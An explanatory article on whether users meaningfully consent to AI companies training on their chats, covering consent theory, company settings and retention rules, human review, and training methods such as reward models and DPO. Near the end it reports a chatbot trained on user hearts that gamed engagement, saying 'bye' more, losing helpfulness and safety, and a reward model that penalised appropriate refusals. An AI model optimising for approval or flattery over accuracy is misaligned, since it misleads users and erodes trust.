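# Meaningful consent for training AI models on user conversations

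## What does it mean to consent to training on conversations?

An AI chatbot answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a mathematical system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI (which runs ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) often release new models, which are trained partly on conversation data from people who used earlier ones. Conversation data consists of the prompts, files, images and voice a user gives the chatbot, the chatbot's replies, and any ratings the user leaves. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policies and help documents from six US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026) reported the same of most major chatbots.

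Most of these companies let users turn training off and treat those who leave it on as having consented. Lawyers, philosophers and privacy researchers disagree about whether leaving the setting on counts as consent, and some doubt that consent is the right thing to ask for.

### One message, from the chat window to a later model

Marta, an invented user, has a blood test report she doesn't understand, and her doctor can't see her for nine days. She uploads a photo of the report to a chatbot and asks whether her level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, is dangerously high. She adds that her brother Tomas has haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body absorbs too much iron, and that he hasn't told their parents. The chatbot explains the number and suggests she ask her doctor about a genetic test. Marta types "thank you, that really helps" and closes the app.

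Many people do this. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) describes users who upload test results and ask about symptoms. In it, Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, points out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects data only when it is held by certain parties, such as healthcare providers and insurers. Marta's clinic must protect her report under HIPAA, but the copy she uploads herself generally loses that protection.

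The company can now do four things with the exchange, and it is easy to run them together.

- **Answering.** The company's servers break the message into small units of text, run them through the model and send back a reply. The model itself stays exactly as it was.
- **Remembering.** The company stores a log of the chat so that Marta can reopen it. Many chatbots also save facts from it, such as her high ferritin, and supply them to the model when she next asks something. This changes the answers Marta gets and nobody else's.
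- **Checking for abuse.** Automated filters, and sometimes employees, look through chats for fraud, violence and other forbidden uses.
- **Training.** The company copies the log into a dataset and uses it to adjust a later model, which then answers everybody.

A user can permit one of these uses and refuse another. OpenAI, for example, has separate settings for memory and "model improvement". It also offers a temporary chat that stays out of the user's history, creates no memories and isn't used to train models, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The uses sometimes overlap. At Anthropic, a check for abuse can lead to training. The company's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists a safety flag on a conversation as a separate ground for using it, including to train the models its safeguards team works with.

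Suppose Marta's training setting is on, and the company later collects her log along with many others. Anthropic says it unlinks chats from the user's ID at this point and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Unlinking removes Marta's email address but not what she wrote, and a filter that catches the name Tomas could easily miss "my brother, who hasn't told our parents".

What happens next depends on the stage of training. Developers build a model in several stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in order.

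*Pretraining* comes first and uses the most text. The training software shows the model billions or trillions of examples and has it predict missing pieces. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. After each guess, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next word becomes more likely.

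*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Marta's exchange might be one of them, showing how to explain a lab value to a worried person.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and the software adjusts the weights so that the model gives high-scoring kinds of reply more often.

People can't rate every reply by hand, so those scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model that developers train on human judgments to predict how good a reply is. Marta's thanks could count as one such judgment.

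OpenAI states that the finished model holds only adjusted weights, not copies of its training text. But King and colleagues note that language models sometimes memorise and reproduce personal details, and that isolating the effect of any single piece of training data is practically impossible. So if Marta gives permission, neither she nor the company can trace how her conversations affect the model.

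### What consent does

In ethics and law, consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, borrows the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase for this, "moral magic", and her example that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson describes a person who consents as keeping all her rights but making a limited exception to them for certain people and certain acts, which removes a reason those people had not to do those things.

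Asking for consent to training presupposes that training without it would wrong someone. The wrong is less obvious than it is with surgery. If Marta discusses her health with a chatbot, training on that chat without her permission might break a confidence, deprive her of a say over facts about her own body, or use information she gave for one purpose for another (privacy lawyers call this secondary use). Someone who thinks that training wrongs nobody will regard her consent as unnecessary and won't much care whether it was meaningful.

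Where consent is necessary, it has to meet some conditions. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry, lists five elements that bioethicists often name: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself.

Disclosure means that somebody gives Marta the relevant information, and comprehension means that she understands it. A long notice can disclose everything relevant and still leave her without understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, while others require actual understanding. Nobody can reasonably ask for all the facts. Manson calls the idea of "fully informed" consent nonsense, because every act has endless true descriptions, and a patient who agrees to a blood draw needn't know that the syringe came from Scotland. Manson sets a modest minimum, which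 is that the person must understand that she has the power to permit, what she is doing when she uses it, and something about the act and who will perform it. If Marta has never heard of the training setting, she doesn't meet the first of these conditions.

Consent isn't voluntary if it is coerced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone much worse off than she is now, or than she has a right to be, if she refuses. Losing access to a chatbot probably isn't a serious enough loss to count. Manipulation and the lack of a decent alternative are more plausible worries. The standard example of the second is a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial, and philosophers disagree about whether that patient's consent is voluntary.

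Competence is the ability to make a particular decision, so it can differ from one decision to the next. Manson gives the example of a person with dementia who can decide whether to let a neighbour in but not whether to have major surgery. Among chatbot users, this condition for consent matters most for children.

Finally, consent requires an act that expresses it, though the act needn't involve words. A patient who silently holds out an arm to a nurse with a needle consents, because by convention the gesture means that. Policies that let doctors take organs from the dead unless the person had objected rest on a weaker inference. Critics call this "presumed consent" a fiction, since no convention gives that silence a meaning. Leaving a training setting unchanged might be like holding out an arm or like not objecting to organ donation, and whether it counts as consent depends largely on which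 it resembles.

### Which acts the permission covers

Even good consent permits only certain people to do certain things, and philosophers call these limits the scope of consent. In Manson's example, a woman who lets one person into her home hasn't let in anyone else, and hasn't agreed to a kiss. In Marta's case, it's unclear what "improve the model" covers. It might include a contractor reading her log, a reward model trained on her thanks, or a product the company hasn't thought of yet.

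Vagueness alone doesn't invalidate such a permission. Manson considers biobanks, which store human samples for research that can't be specified when the donor signs. A donor can validly permit "research" without knowing the projects because the permission, though broad, has limits. It doesn't allow the sale of her data or its use by police or insurers. Informed consent in medicine requires more specific information than this, which is why biobanks remain controversial. Permission to train on conversations could work the same way if the company stated the limits clearly.

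On Manson's account, the scope of consent depends partly on what the person intends to permit and partly on background norms about which acts need permission at all. People can also adjust the scope by talking, as when the owner of a camera agrees to lend it for five days but not seven. Philosophers disagree about cases where the owner has an unusual restriction in mind and could easily mention it but doesn't. Some hold that the private intention still limits what the borrower may do, while others hold that only the expressed permission counts. A settings page leaves little room for any of this. With a single on-off switch, Marta can't allow training on her spelling questions but exclude her blood test. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of writers and artists, for whom opting out of training is an all-or-nothing choice about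 every future use.

Scope also limits whose rights a person can set aside. Parents can permit a doctor to treat their own child, but not the neighbours' child. Similarly, Marta may be able to permit the use of her ferritin level, but not of Tomas's diagnosis. That permission would have to come from Tomas, who has never seen the settings page.

### Opt-in, opt-out and default

Under an *opt-in* arrangement, the company uses a person's data only if they act to allow it, while under an *opt-out* arrangement, it uses the data unless they act to stop it. The *default* is the setting that applies to a person who does nothing, so it determines whether the company uses the data of everyone who never finds the setting. It can also determine what happens to conversations from before a person changes the setting. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that after a user opts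 out, new conversations will not train its models. If Marta finds the setting a month after her blood test, that commitment does not cover her earlier chat about it.

The literature uses "opt-in" and "opt-out" loosely. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, use "default opt-in setting" to mean that companies enrol users automatically, which is opt-out in the sense used here. Some systems are hybrids. In 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to our consumer terms* that existing users would have to choose whether to allow training in order to keep using Claude. Whether such a choice works more like opt-in or opt-out depends largely on the default setting.

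### Recorded, lawful, adequate

The company may hold a record showing that Marta accepted its terms on a certain date and that her training setting was on. This is *recorded* permission, and it proves only that a screen appeared and a button worked. Doctors have long confused the record of consent with consent itself. The encyclopedia entry on the elements of consent cites polls in which most US physicians took informed consent to mean a signed form or a disclosure.

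Whether permission is *legally valid* depends on local law. Solove describes a US approach, "notice and choice", under which a company posts a notice and the law treats people who don't opt out as having consented. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't accept inaction as consent, and requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". It also lets companies process some data on grounds other than consent. OpenAI relies on one of these grounds, *legitimate interest*, for the personal information in its training data. Under this ground, the company's interest must pass a balancing test against the person's.

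Permission is *ethically adequate* when it meets the conditions above to a degree that suits the stakes. It can exist without a record, as when one friend tells another they can repeat a story. A company can also have a flawless record of permission that satisfies local law, even though Marta never knew she gave it.

### The dispute

A company that trains on conversations unless the user objects is treating opt-out as enough, because it has given notice, the opt-out setting works, and adults may ignore both. *Online consent* (Chomanski and Lauwaert, 2023) supports part of this view. It discusses privacy policies in general, and argues that the consent people ordinarily give to them is largely unproblematic because people have a right not to know, much as patients may decline medical information.

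King and colleagues want policymakers to require opt-in for training. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, ask for more than a click to opt in or out. Under their standard of "demonstrably informed consent", whoever designs the consent screen would have to produce reliable evidence that the person's consent was real.

Others think the debate over switches puts too much emphasis on consent. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Informed Consent*, argues that policymakers rely too heavily on it to protect privacy online. Solove argues that opt-in and opt-out both fail, since even experts can't fully foresee what algorithms will do with personal data. He would keep consent, because people should be free to trade their data, but it would give the company only a weak licence, with duties to be loyal and to avoid unreasonable risk. Medical ethics has a precedent for relying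 even less on consent. In studies of anonymised health records, the main danger is a security breach, which few patients can assess, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that legal and technical safeguards may protect them better than a consent form. In Marta's case, that approach would mean deciding whether a company may put her brother's diagnosis into a training set at all, regardless of how she had set her switch.

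## What do companies do with conversations, and what do users agree to?

Suppose Marta turns off the training setting a week after her blood test. In ChatGPT, the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is under Data controls in Settings. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Marta keeps her chat history when she turns it off.

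OpenAI can still train on some of what she types afterwards. How much she has agreed to, and how much she can take back, depends on rules that companies mostly explain in help pages.

### What the switch covers

ChatGPT's voice mode has its own control for training. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also has a separate control for the extra material it draws from a user's coding environment, and changing the main setting does not affect that control. If Marta uses ChatGPT without signing in, her choice applies only in that browser.

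Rated chats are the exception most likely to affect her. If she presses thumbs up or thumbs down after opting out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. By approving the explanation of ferritin, she would also make her brother's diagnosis available for training. Another exception covers Trusted Access, a set of programmes for more sensitive work such as cybersecurity. OpenAI may use some of those sessions to improve its models even when the main switch is off, and says it does so to strengthen safeguards against misuse.

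Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly lists chats the user has allowed it to use, chats flagged for safety review, and material from people who explicitly join a programme such as its trusted testers. Anthropic may also train on chats that users rate. As at OpenAI, a rating covers the whole conversation, which Anthropic then stores for up to five years. Permission to train also covers data from Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's browser. It doesn't cover raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies their contents into the chat. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve its models, even when the user has allowed training.

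Companies treat a rating as a new permission that overrides the earlier refusal. In 2025, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* described pressing the thumbs button as giving "explicit permission". That is plausible if the user knows what the button does. At least one of OpenAI's feedback forms includes a note that the company may train on the current chat, but someone who misses the note thinks she is grading one answer. A safety flag is harder to describe as permission, since an automated system raises it and the user has no say.

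OpenAI's opt-out doesn't cover older chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning the setting off in Claude also excludes older chats from future training, but it doesn't remove them from training runs already under way or from finished models. If Marta finds the setting a month late, she is somewhat better off with Claude, provided no training run has used her chat in the meantime.

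Marta could also delete the chat. Both companies say they clear deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions. One of OpenAI's exceptions covers chats it has already de-identified, by removing or masking details that point to a person, and separated from the user's account. De-identification gives Marta some protection, but under this exception she can't remove the chat from OpenAI's systems by deleting it. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules, and it keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years.

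### Who reads the chats

Training on conversations often involves people reading them. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers open a user's content to improve its models, unless the user opts out. Whether or not the user opts out, the same people can open it to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support and fix faults, and handle legal matters.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how that last kind of access works, based on leaked documents and real prompts. OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate and criticise the replies. Some of the documents show them training ChatGPT not to present itself as human-like and to be less inclined to flatter users or agree with them at the cost of accuracy. Many users would presumably welcome both aims, but a person who works with the prompts told Cox that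 users don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they see a chat. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. It also warns that its filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

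Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt, even though memory and training have separate settings. According to Constantin, the summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. If ChatGPT has saved Marta's high ferritin as a memory, a contractor checking its answer to her question about a cake recipe might also read about her blood test.

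Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer, then pointed to a help page after publication. OpenAI now discloses this in its help pages and asks people there not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed or used. The advice is sensible, but Marta opened the app to ask a sensitive question.

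Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, only a small number of people involved in training have access to conversations. Otherwise, Anthropic says, its employees can't open a conversation by default unless the user shares it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage rules.

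A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information contractors see, but lets those working on personalisation access some of it. King and colleagues cite contract workers who told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information in Meta's chats. The reporters identified at least one person from chat data the workers shared.

### Six companies, 28 documents

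King and colleagues' Stanford study remains the most detailed comparison of the large US developers. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which together hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market by some estimates.

The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything about the chatbot. They then opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents a new user would see during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This gave them 28 documents, some formal policies and others FAQs.

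They coded the documents by hand, marking each passage with the practice it described, such as collecting, keeping or sharing a type of data. Most of their categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which binds all six companies when they serve Californians. They took others from European law and added new ones for matters that neither law addresses, such as training data. A second team member reviewed each person's coding. The team didn't use language models for the coding because it didn't trust their accuracy.

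One of the study's two results tables compares company practices. It lists five companies as training on chats by default and Amazon as "Not Specified", with no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta. It also lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, though according to the text, all six companies appear to keep some chat data that long, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

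The other table lists eight possible sources of training data, including uploaded documents, uploaded images, user feedback and data from a company's other products. Of its 48 entries, 22 are "Not Specified", meaning that the policies were ambiguous or didn't address the source. Meta said it trained on posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages. Microsoft used data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with ads. Only Microsoft described removing specific details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

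The study's tables and text don't always match. According to the text, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may train on images users upload, but the table lists "No" for Google and "Not Specified" for the other two. The table also lists an opt-out for Google, while the text says there is no clear way to opt out. The headline finding that all six companies train by default depends, in Amazon's case, on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, because Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training. Some of these mismatches may be errors, but they also fit the study's main criticism that the companies' documents are very hard to piece together, even for researchers.

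In nearly every case, King and colleagues found that a secondary document described practices the main privacy policy left out. To find out what OpenAI did with chats, they had to read its main policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents. A user could therefore read the whole main policy and every email and still not know what she had agreed to.

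A study of policies can't show what happened to any particular chat. Companies often write that they "may" train on something, and King and colleagues assume that companies do so unless they rule it out. That assumption is prudent for a user, but it is weak evidence of how much of the data companies use. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only a few US companies, didn't collect every secondary document and, apart from Anthropic's later change, examined policies at a single point in time.

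Some entries in the study's table are now out of date. OpenAI's help pages now list images and files among the content it may use, and they state the rule on rated chats. The table had "Not Specified" for all of these. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported in August 2026 that Google would train by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, but would let them opt out. Meta now offers an Incognito Chat, designed so that its servers see a query only to answer it and store nothing. This helps users who plan ahead, but it doesn't let them opt out of training on ordinary chats. The general default seems unchanged, since Barrett still found it at most major chatbots in September 2026.

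In the table below, the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on their 2026 help pages. Those for the other four companies come mainly from King and colleagues' study and describe practices as of May 2025. A dash means the study was unclear on that point.

| Company | Training by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Human review | Still used after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
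| OpenAI | Yes | Data controls or privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Staff and contractors | Rated chats, some Trusted Access sessions |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Privacy settings | Up to 5 years in training data; deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions | A small number of staff | Rated chats, chats flagged for safety |
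| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months unless the user changes it; 3 years for reviewed chats | Yes | – |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta needs them | Contractors | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely | – | – |
| Amazon | Yes, according to a notice in the chatbot | – | Indefinitely | Possible, according to the same notice | – |

### Anthropic's pop-up, step by step

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was the only one of these companies that told users it wouldn't train on their conversations by default, apart from rated and flagged chats. On 28 August 2025 it announced a change, and existing users began to see a pop-up window. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) describe how it worked. If Marta had used Claude at the time, she would have gone through the following.

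1. She opens Claude and sees a window headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a large "Accept" button.
2. The same window contains a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude". It is already on, so she has to turn it off if she doesn't want Anthropic to train on her chats.
3. If she presses "Accept" without touching the switch, the new terms apply at once. Anthropic may train on her new chats and keep them for up to five years.
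4. If she turns the switch off before accepting, she gets the new terms without the training, and Anthropic's existing 30-day retention period continues to apply.
5. If she puts off the decision, nothing changes until the deadline. After that, she has to choose before she can go on using Claude. The deadline was first 28 September, and Anthropic later moved it to 8 October.

The change applied to old chats only if the user resumed them, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose Marta had discussed Tomas with Claude in June, when Anthropic did not train on chats by default, and returned to the same chat in November to ask one more question. The new terms would apply to that chat, and since Anthropic says it may use the entire related conversation, they probably cover what she wrote in June as well.

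According to Anthropic's current help pages, the 30-day period is how long the company takes to clear a deleted chat from its storage, which suggests that a chat Marta leaves in her history can stay there longer.

Anthropic described all this as giving users a choice. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, Wheeler (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions have some merit. Users who never responded to the pop-up lost access to Claude, but their chats weren't added to the training data. However, people who want to keep using a service press "Accept", and anyone who did only that had agreed to training, so for them it was an opt-out. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, also allows the company to train on chats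 "unless you opt out through your account settings".

The design also combined separate decisions. One button confirmed both acceptance of the terms, which was required to keep using the service, and the choice about training, which was optional. The switch controlled both training and retention, so Marta couldn't agree to training on condition that Anthropic deleted her chats after a year.

Anthropic said it made the change because the data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. It justified keeping data longer by pointing to the time it takes to build a model. According to heise's *Opt-out required* (2025), models released at that time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and Anthropic expected that consistent data over long periods would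 make models' behaviour more stable. This is a reasonable argument for keeping data longer than 30 days, but a weaker one for keeping it for five years, which is more than twice the longest development time cited.

Critics focused on the default. Wheeler placed the change among practices that have raised concerns about users' agency. King and colleagues argue that most people never change a default, especially one whose effects they can't see. They also object to the wording of OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", which they say is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. "You can help improve Claude" makes a similar appeal. Neither label may go as far as making people feel guilty, but both mention a benefit of agreeing and neither mentions a drawback.

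Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026. Its summary of the changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, assures users that they still control whether Anthropic uses their conversations to improve its models.

### Why business customers get the opposite default

If Marta uploads her ferritin result to her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on it unless she has opted out, but if her doctor types the same result into the clinic's ChatGPT for Healthcare account, OpenAI won't train on it unless the clinic has opted in. OpenAI also requires an opt-in for its other products for organisations and for its API, which lets developers' programs send requests directly to its models. Anthropic likewise excluded its work, government and education products, and its API, from the 2025 change.

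Part of the explanation is legal. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* treats the business customer as the controller of personal data that its staff enter, and Anthropic as the processor. A processor that used the data to train its own models would be serving its own purposes rather than its customer's. With consumers, there is no client organisation, and the AI company itself decides why and how to use the data. That does not settle whether the law allows it to train on the data without asking first.

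Bargaining power probably matters at least as much. A hospital or a bank has secrets to protect and owes its clients confidentiality, so it can refuse to buy a product that puts either at risk. Its lawyers review the contract before anyone uses the product. Marta has no lawyer and nobody to negotiate with, and OpenAI loses little if she cancels her subscription.

Privacy by default depends on having a business contract. King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tier system in which paying customers have privacy by default, but subscribers to ChatGPT Plus or Pro, or to Claude Pro or Max, also pay and still get the consumer default.

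Organisations also get finer control. An account owner on OpenAI's developer platform can choose to share evaluation and fine-tuning data for every project or only for selected ones, and can stop later. Marta would need similar control to share her spelling questions but not her blood test.

King and colleagues use the split to argue that consumers should have an opt-in default too. The split shows that companies can build such a system and sell a product that uses it, perhaps at a profit, but not that they could improve their models as quickly if everyone had that default. Companies may be able to avoid training on business data partly because consumers supply so much. If so, the clinic's privacy depends partly on consumers like Marta not having found the switch to opt out.

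## How are conversations turned into training?

Suppose Marta never finds the switch, and the company collects her chat about ferritin. The company still has to decide whether to use the chat, what to remove from it, and what a later model should learn from it. Companies say little about how they do this for their newest models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an older paper but gives one of the more detailed accounts. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

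### From a log to a new model

The company first logs the text of the conversation, and often other data as well. In 2026 GitHub announced that it would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data may include their prompts, the suggestions they accept or edit, the code around the cursor, file names, and how they move around a project.

Next, the company filters the logs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI removed near-duplicate prompts by looking for long identical openings, and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. It also filtered the training prompts for personal information. It used each customer's prompts for either training or testing, but not both, so the tests measured how well the model served customers whose prompts it hadn't trained on.

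These customers had typed their prompts into a web page called the Playground, where they repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their data. This gave them more notice than Marta gets from a switch in a settings menu.

The next step is labelling, which shows the training software what a good reply looks like. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good replies to some prompts and ranked the model's own replies to others. The training data covered about 13,000 prompts for the written replies and 33,000 for the rankings. Customers supplied many of the prompts, and a chatbot company can now collect both prompts and judgments of the replies from its users.

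After training, developers run automated tests and may try the new model on live users. In an A/B test, they randomly give some people the new model and others the old one, and compare what the two groups do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fast version of the whole process at Cursor, which makes a code editor. In about five hours, the company gathers billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from people using its coding model, converts their reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. Cursor reports that rolling out a version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collecting data for the next step takes only 1.5 to 2 hours, so a programmer can reject a suggestion in the morning and be using a model trained on that rejection by the afternoon.

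### What counts as feedback

A thumbs-up or a heart is explicit feedback, because the user deliberately rates a reply. The company infers implicit feedback from what the user does next. For example, the reply probably missed the point if the user rephrases her question, and it probably helped if she thanks the chatbot.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users got free access in return for sharing their logs. About 82% of the messages expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative about it and 1% were positive.

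Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found much more feedback in the same collection. They classed 26.51% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback, meaning that the user corrected the reply or refined the request. The share is about 36% if we exclude opening messages, which have no reply to comment on. Much of the gap probably comes from how feedback was defined, since Jin and colleagues counted messages that only added a detail. They also used an AI model to classify the messages.

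A user's thanks can be misleading because the user may not know whether the chatbot did the task correctly. Marta's "that really helps" shows that she felt helped, but she can't tell whether the chatbot read her report correctly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this problem with small models that trained every night on the day's apparent successes. In one test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the model had done the task. 80% of the examples the model then learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. In a shopping test, a version that counted polite resignation as success collapsed in three of five runs. These rates may not carry over to real chatbot companies, which use larger models and don't normally retrain them on one person's day, but their users' reactions are also limited by what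 the users know.

### Three ways to train on a conversation

The simplest is to imitate good replies, by fine-tuning the model on conversations that seem to have gone well. The software minimises this quantity, called a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the good reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives that token. If the model already gives every token a probability close to 1, the logarithms are close to 0 and there is little to correct. Imitation does not directly use bad replies, which may be why Jin and colleagues got better results from methods that use both good and bad replies.

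Another route is to train a reward model. If a person has compared two replies to the same message, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ is the reply the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training therefore pushes the preferred reply's score above the other's.

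Chatbot users usually rate a single reply without comparing it to another. The reward model can then estimate the probability $p$ that the reply gets a heart. Its loss is $-\log p$ if the user left a heart and $-\log(1-p)$ if not.

The developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, maximising the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

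over replies $y$ that the chatbot generates. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift towards unusual text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

Developers can also make preference pairs from corrections. Say the chatbot tells Marta that her ferritin is normal, and she replies that it has misread the units. The company has a model rewrite the first answer in light of her complaint. The rewrite becomes the preferred reply and the original becomes the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model, by minimising the average of this loss over all the pairs:

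$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the conversation up to the reply, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it.
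- $\rho(y)$ is the first of these probabilities divided by the second, so it shows how much more or less likely training has made the reply $y$.
- $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ and $\log$ work as in the reward model's loss.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. The software keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss across thousands of pairs.

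As written, these formulas change the probability of the chatbot's replies, not of Marta's own messages, but a reply may repeat what she said about Tomas.

### Meta's hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the hearts that ordinary users can leave on Meta AI's replies. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. The hearts may simply come from people who already liked the product.

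Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. Meta built a dataset of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, to give the reward model enough of them to learn from. Finding those 100,000 hearts takes a pool of about 100 million replies (100,000 ÷ 0.001), though Meta didn't train on all of them. If only a tenth of users had opted in, and they had behaved like everyone else, Meta would have needed about ten times as long to collect the same number of hearts. Each example could also include up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, so one heart could add much more to the dataset than the reply it was attached to.

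The resulting reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores because users rarely give refusals a heart.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three weighted a reward model for helpfulness at 0.7 and one for safety at 0.3, both built on paid annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

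| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

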